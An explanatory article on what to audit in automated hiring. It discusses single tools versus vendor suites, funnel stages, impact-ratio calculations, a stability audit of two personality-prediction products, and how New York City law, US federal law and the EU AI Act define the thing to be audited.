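# Choosing what to audit in automated hiring: single tools, vendor suites and hiring stages

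## Hiring tools, hiring suites and what an audit measures

Automated hiring is the use of software to find, sort, test and choose candidates for jobs. A hiring tool is any program that scores, ranks, filters or classifies people for that purpose, or that prepares information for someone who will. Some researchers and lawmakers call such a tool an "automated decision system", or ADS. The simplest tools are keyword filters that discard resumes that don't mention a required certificate. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their scoring rules from data about past applicants or current employees. Employers adopt hiring tools mainly to fill posts faster and more cheaply, and some also hope for better or more diverse hires. An audit of a hiring tool is a structured examination of how it behaves, most often to check whether it disadvantages some groups of applicants.

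Burrows (2026) observed in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, warned that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Part of the difficulty is that applicants usually go through several programs and can seldom tell which ones affected the decision.

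### The hiring funnel

In *Help Wanted*, a study for the research organization Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) divided hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. The stages form a funnel because each passes on fewer people than it receives. They warned that product details in this market go out of date quickly, so the products below, described as they were in 2018, are best read as examples of product types.

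Sourcing covers everything an employer does to attract candidates, from wording the advertisement to contacting people directly. A jobseeker may hear of an opening only because a matching site showed it to them. On the job board ZipRecruiter, an employer could give an applicant a "thumbs up". The site's algorithm then looked for jobseekers with similar characteristics, prompted them to apply, and marked any resulting applications with a "great match" badge. Jobseekers whom the algorithm judged less compatible were probably less likely to see the posting at all.

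Screening begins once she applies. Chatbots such as Mya asked applicants the employer's basic questions by text message and advanced those whose answers met preset requirements. Ideal, a resume screener, compared the text of each resume with the employer's requirements and past screening and hiring decisions, then gave the applicant a letter grade from A to D. Some employers added a test such as Pymetrics, which had candidates play short games, inferred traits such as attention span and impulsivity, and matched those traits against the profile of the employer's top performers. Employers reject many applicants at this stage, often without a person reading the application.

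For the interview, a candidate might record answers on video. HireVue's software scored such recordings from 0 to 100 using word choice, vocal cues and (in 2018) facial expressions, and an employer could set a score below which the system rejected candidates automatically. The last stage, selection, includes background checks and the job offer. Fama searched public social media posts for signs of harassment or violence. Oracle's recruiting software predicted whether a candidate would accept an offer and updated the prediction as the employer adjusted the salary or bonus.

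Seven programs could have handled this one application, and a person might still have made the hire. Rieke and Bogen found that predictive tools rarely make the decision to hire but often reject applicants automatically. An assessor therefore has to look at who gets rejected and at which stage.

### Single tools and suites

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) point out in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that some vendors sell a single tool for a narrow purpose, while others sell a suite. Their example of a single tool is a resume parser, which employers use to reduce a pool of prospects. It extracts education, earlier jobs and years of experience from a resume and puts them in a form that recruiters can sort. Because a parser takes in one kind of material and is used at one stage of hiring, it is fairly easy to establish what went in, what came out and who went forward.

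A suite is several hiring tools that one vendor sells as one product. It might combine a module that searches for candidates, another that ranks applications, a chatbot, an interview scorer and a dashboard that merges the results into a profile for the hiring manager. The recruiter sees a single interface, but the tools behind it often pass data to each other, so the ranking module may determine which candidates reach the interview scorer.

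Sloane and colleagues also use "suite" for the mixed set of tools that an employer assembles from different vendors. The word is better reserved for one vendor's package, because the two arrangements differ for an assessor. Separate purchases show where one tool in a mixed set stops and another starts, but the invoice for a package doesn't show these boundaries.

Even a product with a single purpose may contain many models. Pymetrics built a separate one for each employer and each position, using game results from that employer's existing staff. Two companies could both use Pymetrics but score their applicants by different rules. Before measuring anything, an assessor therefore needs a unit of analysis, which is the thing the audit describes, measures and draws its conclusion about. Sloane and colleagues chose the individual tool at a specific stage rather than the whole process or the company.

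### What an audit can test

*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) lists four areas that an auditor can examine in a recruitment system: bias, transparency, robustness and privacy. Published audits of hiring tools have concentrated on bias, usually by comparing how often members of different groups pass.

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that a tool or stage passes on. Suppose 100 women and 100 men take an online test, and 30 of the women and 50 of the men pass. The selection rates are 30% and 50%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

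impact ratio for women = (30 / 100) ÷ (50 / 100) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

The ratio is below 0.8, so this test warrants scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. If the men's result had stayed the same, 40 women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which the EEOC (2024) still included in its regulations. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio under four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The rule is only an initial check, and the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring algorithms, called it "merely a rule of thumb" and advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on a test of statistical significance.

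A difference between two groups is statistically significant when it is larger than chance would readily produce if both groups were equally likely to pass. In the example, the women's result is about 2.9 standard deviations below what we would expect under equal treatment, which is beyond the limit of two that Kazim and colleagues give. If 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men had passed, the ratio would also be 0.6, but the women's result would be only about 0.9 standard deviations below the expected one.

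With large samples, by contrast, an impact ratio can clear the four-fifths threshold even when chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. If 45% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men pass, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is about seven standard deviations. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and a ratio above four-fifths may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

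The rule now has less official support in the United States than its wide use suggests. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC has removed the 2023 guidance from its website. The EEOC also plans to rescind its own interpretive rules in the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review; other agencies could continue to apply them. Employers still have reason to do the calculation. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* notes that state agencies and private plaintiffs can bring claims based on unequal outcomes even though the EEOC has stopped pursuing them.

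An impact ratio also depends on how the employer uses the tool. A score from 0 to 100 has no selection rate until someone sets a pass mark, and different pass marks can produce different ratios from the same scores. Rieke and Bogen describe a case in which Black and white candidates pass an assessment at equal rates, but the Black candidates who pass have slightly lower scores on average. The ratio at the pass mark is 1.0, but the Black candidates will still tend to fare worse if recruiters start at the top of a ranked list.

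Equal selection rates, in any case, do not show that a tool is any good. A coin toss would pass men and women at about the same rate and reveal nothing about either. Whether a tool measures what it claims to measure is a question of validity, and for a hiring tool the claim usually concerns performance in a job. Burrows considers this the lasting question that civil rights law puts to any screening device. The Guidelines accept evidence of three sorts:

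- Criterion-related evidence consists of data showing that results predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance.
- Content evidence shows that the test is representative of important aspects of the work, as a typing test might be for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as an aptitude, that matters for doing the job successfully.

Each kind of evidence applies to a particular job, so a vendor cannot simply apply a result for call-center staff to accountants. The evidence needed also depends on how the score is used. Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking people by the same score.

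Stability is easier for an outsider to check. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) call a system stable if small changes in the input lead to small changes in the output. In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, they tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a jobseeker's personality from a resume or a social media profile. Both produced substantially different personality profiles from a person's resume and the same person's LinkedIn page, although the vendors treated the two sources as interchangeable. Crystal's scores also frequently changed when the researchers submitted the same resume as a PDF and as plain text.

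File format has no bearing on personality, and Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither system could count as a valid testing instrument. Consistent measurement is necessary for validity but not sufficient, because a tool can return the same wrong answer every time. To find out whether women pass less often than men, an auditor needs selection rates, which a stability test does not measure.

### Who carries out an audit

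Rhea and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. The company's own employees carry out internal audits, insiders and outsiders work together on cooperative audits, and fully independent auditors carry out external ones. Rhea and colleagues were external auditors when they ran applicants' profiles through Humantic AI and Crystal. Independence limits access, and an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will not normally learn how real applicants fared at a particular employer.

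Vendors often hire outside auditors themselves. The auditor may then see documents, data or code that no external researcher could get, but depends on the vendor for payment. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that this dependence can fundamentally undermine the public value of the result. Because there is no agreed definition of an algorithmic audit, the auditor and client also have wide freedom to decide what to examine, which Brookings illustrates by comparing two cases.

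HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the documentation for one of the company's assessments and concluded that the assessment met a legal standard for nondiscrimination. ORCAA also discussed possible improvements with staff and outside stakeholders. It did not independently analyze HireVue's data or directly test its models, and it acknowledged in its report that the assessment was not representative of HireVue's models in general.

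Pymetrics gave researchers at Northeastern University much more access. They examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, along with documentation, data and source code, and stress-tested the modeling code with artificial data. Pymetrics funded them with a grant, paid before it knew the results, and they kept the right to report publicly. They found that the modeling process met a legal standard for nondiscrimination, but did not publish bias statistics for the finished models.

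The second audit is clearly the stronger evidence, but it is mainly evidence about how Pymetrics built its models. An employer about to screen candidates for a sales job could not have learned from either audit how many women and men would pass at its own cut-off. When a vendor says its product was audited, it is useful to ask which product and which part of it were audited, where it was used, and on whom.

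## Why the unit is one tool at one stage

Sloane and colleagues set out their rule as part of a method for describing hiring tools, a seven-part form they call the socio-technical matrix. Each completed form covers one system at one stage, but to fill it in, an assessor must know how the company uses the system. They chose this unit for their paper and did not present it as a rule for every audit.

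They also added the condition that an assessor who takes one tool as the unit may not assess it as if it "operates free from its context of use". The output of one hiring tool often becomes the input of the next, so a biased outreach tool, for instance, limits what a fair resume ranker can achieve. The assessor therefore needs some facts from outside the tool to reach a conclusion about it.

Suppose two employers buy the same resume ranker. One has recruiters read every application, starting with the highest scores, and the other automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70. An auditor who described the ranker but not how each employer uses it would miss the difference that matters most to applicants, which is whether a low score automatically rules them out.

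### Other units an auditor could choose

The definition of an audit does not settle how much it should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of DNA-analysis software, notes that an auditor may examine a single model or a wider system that includes the people who use it. Sloane and colleagues mention three units under debate: a trained model, a model together with its training data, and a product that may contain several linked models. The employer's whole hiring process is a fourth possibility.

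A trained model is the scoring rule without the software around it. An auditor who has the model can run thousands of test resumes through it, changing one detail at a time to see whether the score moves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that failures can also come from other parts of a system or from how the parts connect. Testing the model alone won't show what happens before and after it runs. For example, a resume program might scramble a two-column page before the model reads it.

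Language models add another layer, the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user input. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that these prompts can introduce bias and argues that auditors must account for them. Two resume screeners could use the same language model and still rank applicants differently because their makers wrote different instructions.

An auditor who also has the training data can investigate where a pattern came from. For a Pymetrics model, an auditor could check whether most of the employees whose game results were used to train it were men. The data would not show who is applying now or where the employer will set the pass mark. Outsiders may not be able to use this unit. Neither Humantic AI nor Crystal published its training data, so Rhea and colleagues could not judge whether the data resembled the people the products scored.

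An auditor who examines a whole product can test how its models work together, and a single vendor is responsible for all of them. But if the product contains a sound skills test and a worthless personality score, a single pass or fail will be wrong about one of them. A product counts as one tool only when all its models serve one purpose at one stage, as when one model extracts text from resumes and another ranks them.

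The employer's process includes human decisions, so it is the unit to audit to find out whom the employer hired and how each group fared overall. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, used records from the full recruitment pipeline to measure what an evaluation of the model alone misses. But overall hiring figures don't show which step caused a gap, or whether a personality test used in the process measures personality. Methods for auditing larger systems are also less settled. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how AI systems fit into larger ones, 65.5% of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

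One tool at one stage is larger than a model and usually smaller than a suite. It includes the file reader, the settings and the pass mark as well as the model, so an auditor can follow an application from its arrival to the result the recruiter sees. The auditor still can't tell who would have applied if the employer had advertised differently, or who eventually got the job.

### Reasons for the rule

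Sloane and colleagues don't argue separately for their unit, but we can draw a reason for it from their wider argument. They object that auditors focus on performance metrics and neglect the claim a tool depends on, and these claims differ from tool to tool. Codility, which tests programmers, relies on the idea that results on a coding exercise predict job skills. A program that scores trustworthiness from a video interview relies on the idea that facial expressions or pupil size reveal a person's inner state. According to Sloane and colleagues, claims of this second kind have largely not been shown to be scientifically valid.

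An employer might use both a coding test and a video scoring program to fill one vacancy. The auditor would need different evidence for each, and good results for the coding test would not support the video score. This is a strong reason to keep the unit small enough that the audit tests only one claim.

Some newer products make that harder. The job site Indeed describes its Talent Scout as a hiring agent that helps with sourcing, matching and outreach. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2023 guidance dealt mainly with systems that make predictions for discrete decisions, but the Forum (2026) notes that employers now also use generative and agentic systems to draft messages and summarize information about candidates. Finding a candidate and judging how well the candidate matches a job are different tasks that can go wrong in different ways, even when one agent does both. The argument still applies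 to such a product, but it supports auditing each function separately, and a single function may be much less than the employer bought.

There are also two practical reasons for a small unit, neither of them from Sloane and colleagues. One is that the auditor can report a fault to someone who can fix it. If scores change with the file format, the vendor can repair the file reader, and if a pass mark excludes too many people, the employer can lower it. Neither would learn much about what to fix from a finding that the company hires too few women.

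This advantage weakens when the fault lies between two tools. For example, one vendor's parser might drop some employment dates, and another vendor's ranker might then mark the applicant down for a gap in employment. An auditor who looks only at the ranker will find a low score that follows correctly from the input. To find the cause, the auditor has to know where the input came from, so the condition about context cannot be optional.

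Auditing one tool at one stage also makes products easier to compare. Rhea and colleagues ran the same people's resumes and profiles through two competing products, which would have been far harder with two employers' entire hiring processes. How far such a result applies elsewhere depends on what the auditor measured. If a product reads a PDF differently from plain text, other employers with the same version and settings should expect the same problem. But a selection rate also depends on who applies and where the employer sets the pass mark. Rhea and colleagues warn that auditors must assess adverse impact separately for each employer.

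### The seven-element matrix

Sloane and colleagues filled in their matrix for four screening products: Hiretual, Codility, Pymetrics and Humantic AI. The right-hand column below paraphrases their entries for Humantic AI.

| Element | What the assessor records | Entry for Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The name of the product | Humantic |
| Funnel stage | Where in the hiring process it operates | Screening |
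| Goal | What employers are meant to use it for | Assessing personality |
| Data | The data for training, testing and running it | Resume, LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile |
| Function | How it works and what it optimizes for | Matches people to jobs by personality profile |
| Assumption | Why the data should help an employer choose | Personality is a good predictor of job fit |
| Epistemological roots | Where the assumption comes from and what its critics say | Personality types: the idea that personality is stable over time and predicts performance |

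An assessor can take the name and the stage from sales material. For the data and the function, Sloane and colleagues recommend interviewing developers and hiring managers and inspecting the data and models directly. They completed their own four examples using only public product information and historical research. As a result, the data entry for Humantic AI lists what the product reads about a person but not what the vendor trained it on. The examples show how to use the form, but they are not audits of the products.

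"Epistemological roots" are the origins of a tool's claim to know something about an applicant. According to Sloane and colleagues, existing audits may cover a tool's goal, data and function but generally leave out its underlying assumption, the roots of that assumption and the influence of other tools. This omission can make an audit worthless. A vendor may show that its video tool works exactly as intended, but if the tool was meant to read honesty from a face, the demonstration gives an employer no reason to trust the score.

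The last row is the hardest to use well. For Pymetrics, Sloane and colleagues listed eugenics there, to which they trace the idea that ability is innate and that testing can reveal it. That disreputable history is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show that a game score fails to predict performance. Codility's roots in vocational aptitude testing don't make any particular coding exercise valid either. Sloane and colleagues allow that an audit may find the underlying idea sound, and the row is best treated as a source of questions for the auditor to investigate.

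Funnel stage affects the meaning of the other entries. A personality profile that leads to automatic rejection at screening has different consequences from the same profile used by an interviewer to prepare questions. The stage also indicates which tools may have been used earlier. Sloane and colleagues connect funnel stage with "cross-model contamination", their term for how one tool's faults can pass into another.

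A one-word entry such as "screening" doesn't show that a chatbot has already turned away a third of the applicants, or that another vendor's parser produced the text of each resume. An assessor should therefore also name the tools that come immediately before and after this one. The entry should include the employer's own settings too, because the matrix has no separate row for them.

### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

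The last entry for Humantic AI can be tested. If personality is stable over time, a tool that measures it should give the same person similar scores on different occasions. Rhea and colleagues, who included Sloane, designed their audit to check whether the products met their vendors' own assumptions of this kind. They therefore did not have to decide whether personality predicts job performance.

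They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied resumes and 92 supplied links to LinkedIn profiles. They then bought ordinary subscriptions to both products and ran the experiments between November 2020 and September 2021. Both products scored people on the four traits measured by DiSC, a behavioral test. These are dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI called calculativeness). Humantic AI also scored the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The DiSC website advises against using DiSC scores for pre-employment screening.

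For each comparison, the researchers changed one feature of the input and kept the others as constant as they could. They measured agreement by rank correlation. A value of 1 means the candidates came out in the same order both times, and a value near 0 means the two orders were almost unrelated. Following a standard textbook on psychological measurement, they treated 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard. The table gives the range of correlations across traits.

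| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the resume | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Resume replaced by LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | As low as 0.090 |
| Same resume, about a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

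Crystal's results for resumes and LinkedIn profiles are the clearest evidence. The researchers scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the resumes, so neither a software update nor a change in the person can explain why the two scores disagreed. An employer who scored some applicants from resumes and others from LinkedIn would have ranked them partly by which source it used.

The file-format result is a little less secure because four months passed between scoring the PDFs and scoring the plain text. The researchers discounted this gap because Crystal's scores had not changed in a one-month test, but that test cannot entirely rule out an update during the other three months. Still, the individual changes were large. Two participants' steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60 when Crystal read a PDF instead of plain text, while two other participants scored about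 half as high with the PDF.

Some of the Humantic AI comparisons also involved runs about four months apart, which complicates their interpretation. One comparison avoids this problem because the researchers scored the participants' original resumes and LinkedIn profiles at the same time. It covers the 27 people whose resumes made no reference to LinkedIn. Correlations between the two sources ranged from −0.310 to 0.297, so the resulting rankings were nearly unrelated.

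The researchers also found a reason why adding a LinkedIn link changed the scores so much. When Humantic AI received a document with both a LinkedIn address and an email address, it took information from the LinkedIn profile and permanently linked that profile to the email address. When the researchers submitted resumes that were blank except for an email address already linked to a profile, the product returned the earlier personality score. In one case, it linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

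An employer's hiring figures would not show any of this. If errors of this kind fall equally on women and men, the two groups will pass at similar rates, giving an impact ratio close to 1, even though individual applicants get arbitrary results. An auditor who tested Crystal's model by entering the same text repeatedly would also have found nothing wrong, because the answers were identical. Finding the faults required submitting the same person's information to the complete tool in different forms. An auditor of the whole hiring process could do that too, but that part of the work would be a tool-level audit.

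Rhea and colleagues worked outside any employer, which limited their audit. Both products could compare candidates with an ideal profile and produce a "match" or "job fit" score, but they left these scores out because they did not know how employers defined the ideal or where they set their thresholds. They therefore can't tell us how many applicants lost an interview because of an unstable score. Their participants were also few and similar to one another, so the exact correlations might differ for nurses or sales staff.

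### The two products since the audit

Both vendors now describe their products differently. In July 2026, Crystal's hiring page advertised a tool that produces an interview guide from a role description and an assessment completed by the candidate. Crystal promised structure "without reducing candidates to a score". In its *Trust Center*, a set of answers for business customers, the company says its system does not rank or score people or make employment decisions. It also says it does not evaluate the system on the accuracy of decisions, because the system makes none.

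The company's own pages are inconsistent, however. Crystal still tells employers in its help center how to get a "Job Fit Score" and evaluate all the candidates for a job as a group. This page may be out of date, since its video is from 2023. An assessor would have to check which functions a particular employer's account has. Even if the score is gone, an interviewer who reads a personality report may treat the candidate differently because of it, so the report's accuracy still matters.

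Humantic AI now presents itself mainly as a "Buyer Intelligence" platform for salespeople. Its homepage offers DISC personality profiles of potential customers but no hiring product. However, the company has not clearly left recruitment. In a separate summary of its business, it lists recruiting teams among its users and "enhancing hiring communication" among its uses.

Repeating the audit could be difficult. Humantic AI's *Terms of Service* (2023), last updated in July 2024, forbid customers from using its results in relation to "any form of benchmarking". A researcher who bought a subscription and compared scores, as Rhea and colleagues did, might now breach the contract.

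The published correlations are therefore evidence about the versions that Rhea and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021, and may not hold for either product today. Crystal would also need a new entry in the matrix. If an employer uses it only as the hiring page describes, its funnel stage is now interviewing, and an auditor would have to study both how the tool produces its profiles and how interviewers use the guides.

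## What the law counts as the thing to be audited

A researcher can choose to audit one tool at one stage, as Sloane and colleagues did. An assessor working to satisfy a law has less freedom, because the law may already define what to examine, and that definition may be narrower or wider than the product an employer bought. Of the rules below, only New York City's requires an independent bias audit. The others require documents or notices, or make employers liable for discrimination, and their definitions determine what an employer must be able to explain or defend.

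Suppose a retailer uses four programs to hire store managers:

- An outreach program finds likely candidates online and invites them to apply.
- A machine-learning model scores each resume from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects applicants who score below 70.
- A transcription program turns recorded interviews into text.
- An interview scorer grades the text, and the hiring manager averages that grade with their own.

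Which of these programs a law covers depends on where the retailer is hiring.

### New York City: the automated employment decision tool

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, a company or employment agency may screen people with an automated employment decision tool, or AEDT, only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law and the city's 2023 rules define an AEDT by three conditions, which concern its technique, its output and its role in the decision.

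The technique must be machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. Under the rules, this means the program generates a prediction or classification, and a computer at least partly determines which inputs to use and how much each should count. A filter that discards resumes without a required certificate would not qualify if a person wrote the rule. An earlier draft also required developers to have refined the program through cross-validation (repeated checks against data held back from training) or with training and testing data. The city dropped this requirement from the final version, as the National Law Review reported, and so widened the definition.

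The program must also produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking. The rules exclude the output of programs that only translate or transcribe existing text, such as one that converts a resume from a PDF. The retailer's transcription program therefore needs no audit of its own. Its mistakes could still keep applicants from getting the job, because the interview scorer grades the transcripts.

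The last condition is that the output must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The rules recognize three ways for this to happen:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The retailer's resume scorer meets this condition because it rejects applicants on its score alone. The interview scorer does not, because its grade counts for exactly half. If the retailer raised that share to 51%, the interview scorer would need an audit.

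Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that employers therefore appear free to use a tool without an audit when its output falls outside these three cases. A vendor cannot tell from the software alone whether its product is an AEDT, because that depends on how each customer uses the output.

The weighting test is especially awkward to apply to a suite. If an employer gives equal weight to three machine-generated scores, the test, read literally, would cover none of them, because none counts for more than the others. But if software combined the scores into one overall rating and the employer relied on that rating alone, the rating could be a simplified output. The auditor would then have to test it, even if no one had examined the three scores separately.

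#### Which stages count

The law applies to screening, which the rules define as determining whether someone should be selected or advanced. In its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that screening can happen at any point in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses an AEDT only to sort resumes before interviews still needs an audit.

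Coverage begins when a person applies, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position in the form the employer requires. The department's answers therefore exclude tools that employers use to search a resume bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications, so the retailer's outreach program is outside the law. If that program never contacts qualified older women, the required audit will not reveal the omission.

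The law can cover one feature of a product and not another. ZipRecruiter's prompts to jobseekers count as outreach, which the law doesn't cover, but its "great match" badge tags an actual application and would bring the product within the law if an employer gave it enough weight.

Of the retailer's four programs, then, only the resume scorer needs a bias audit in New York City.

#### What the required figures describe

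The law requires the audit to assess the tool's disparate impact, meaning its unequal effect on different groups. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to compare them by age or disability. The tool is the legal unit of the audit, but the required figures do not always measure its effect alone.

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates. The rules give the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply, 40 of whom are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT". If recruiters chose those 40 after looking at the tool's recommendations, the 40% rate also reflects the recruiters' choices, so it describes the hiring stage more than the tool.

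For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. This rate does not depend on the employer's pass mark. Suppose the retailer's resume scorer assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. But if only 30 men and 15 women reach the retailer's pass mark of 70, the impact ratio at that mark is 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.5. An applicant who saw only the published 0.82 could not tell that women were half as likely as men to pass. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may also report the ratio at the actual pass mark.

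Employers and employment agencies that use a hiring tool are legally responsible for making sure it is audited, even if the vendor arranges the audit. The auditor may combine data from several customers.

The 2021 definition remains in use. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page lists the rules as adopted, effective July 5, 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. It adopted the 2021 definition by reference and added no new audit duty for employers.

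### US federal law: the selection procedure

No federal law requires a private employer to commission a bias audit of every hiring tool. Employers examine their tools partly because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make them liable for disparate impact, even if they did not intend to discriminate. An employer can be liable if a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, a plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

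The Uniform Guidelines define a "selection procedure" as any measure, combination of measures or procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The term covers written tests, education requirements, casual interviews and unscored application forms. Technique is irrelevant, so the term also covers the hiring manager's own grade and the certificate filter that New York City's law doesn't cover. The Guidelines exclude recruitment practices, so, like New York City's law, they don't cover the retailer's outreach program.

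A selection procedure can be a combination of measures, so the term does not settle whether to examine one test or the whole process. Under the Guidelines, an employer first checks the "bottom line", the result of the total selection process for a job, by comparing how often members of each group get the job. If the total process has an adverse impact, the employer should then examine each component. If it does not, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine the components, and will not usually take action over any one of them.

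Agencies may still examine a component if it helps perpetuate job assignments created by past discrimination, or if courts or agencies have generally found it unrelated to the job in similar circumstances. Otherwise, the employer starts with the whole hiring process and examines individual tools only if the process as a whole shows adverse impact. New York City took its method of calculating rates from the Guidelines but applied it directly to the individual tool.

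#### Connecticut v. Teal

The bottom-line rule describes when agencies will act, but it doesn't define what the law allows. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about promotions in a state welfare department. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had been provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, they had to pass a written test, which they failed.

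Those who passed went onto a list from which the state later chose supervisors, considering past work performance, recommendations and seniority. The state made the promotions after the four had sued and about a month before trial. The figures for Black and white candidates were:

| Group | Took the test | Passed | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 48 | 26 (54.2%) | 11 (22.9%) |
| White candidates | 259 | 206 (79.5%) | 35 (13.5%) |

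On the test, the impact ratio for Black candidates was 54.2 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.68, well below four-fifths. Over the whole process, Black candidates were about 1.7 times as likely as white candidates to be promoted. The later choice more than reversed the effect of the test, because 42% of the Black candidates on the list were promoted, compared with 17% of the white candidates.

Connecticut argued that this final result was a complete defense, but the Court rejected the argument five to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that good treatment of other members of the group does not make up for losing it. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test could not benefit from the generous later stage because they never reached it. Connecticut therefore had to show that the test was job-related.

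Justice Powell, in dissent, replied that disparate impact is by nature a comparison between groups, so a court should compare how the groups fared in the overall result. He also pointed out that an employer could get around the ruling by making the test score one factor in a single overall decision instead of a barrier, because any disparity would then show only in the overall result.

Powell's warning applies well to modern vendor suites, because software can easily merge several scores into one rating. *Teal* strongly supports examining the retailer's resume scorer by itself, because everyone who scores below 70 is rejected. *Teal* gives less direct support for examining the interview scorer by itself, because that score contributes to an average and has no pass rate of its own.

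#### When the parts cannot be separated

In 1989, the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that people who sue must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity. Congress kept this requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so a person must show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. But Congress added an exception that lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the person can show that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

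An explanatory memorandum in the congressional record illustrates this with minimum height and weight requirements that an employer uses together to measure strength. A court may analyze the two requirements together because they are parts of one criterion. For the same reason, a court might be able to analyze a resume reader and a ranking model together if they jointly produce one score.

Separability can also depend on records. If the retailer keeps each resume score and each rejection, an analyst can calculate the scorer's effect. A rejected applicant has a much better argument that no one can separate the parts if a suite blends resume, test and interview results into one rating and stores only that rating. But the applicant has to prove this, and it is not enough to show that one vendor sold the parts together or that the employer would find the analysis inconvenient.

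#### Federal enforcement

The EEOC retreated from disparate-impact claims after President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to deprioritize such enforcement. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the EEOC's planned withdrawal from the Uniform Guidelines would not overturn *Teal* or the 1991 Act. Private plaintiffs can also bring claims against vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed claims to proceed against a vendor as the employers' agent.

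State law may matter more in practice. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* compares a recent change to New York State's Human Rights Law with New York City's audits. The state amendment requires an employer defending a practice to show that it serves a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. The city does not require an employer to act on a poor audit result, but a rejected applicant could use that result in a discrimination claim.

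### The European Union: an AI system and its intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates each "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition generally excludes a filter that only follows rules written by people.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for ordinary hiring software apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The purposes listed in Annex III of the Act include recruiting or selecting people, and the list specifically mentions placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

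This covers the outreach program, which both New York City and the Uniform Guidelines leave out, and the interview scorer, whatever weight the hiring manager gives to its grade. The transcription program might not be covered, because the Act exempts some listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption is not available to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. The resume scorer does this, so it cannot be exempt.

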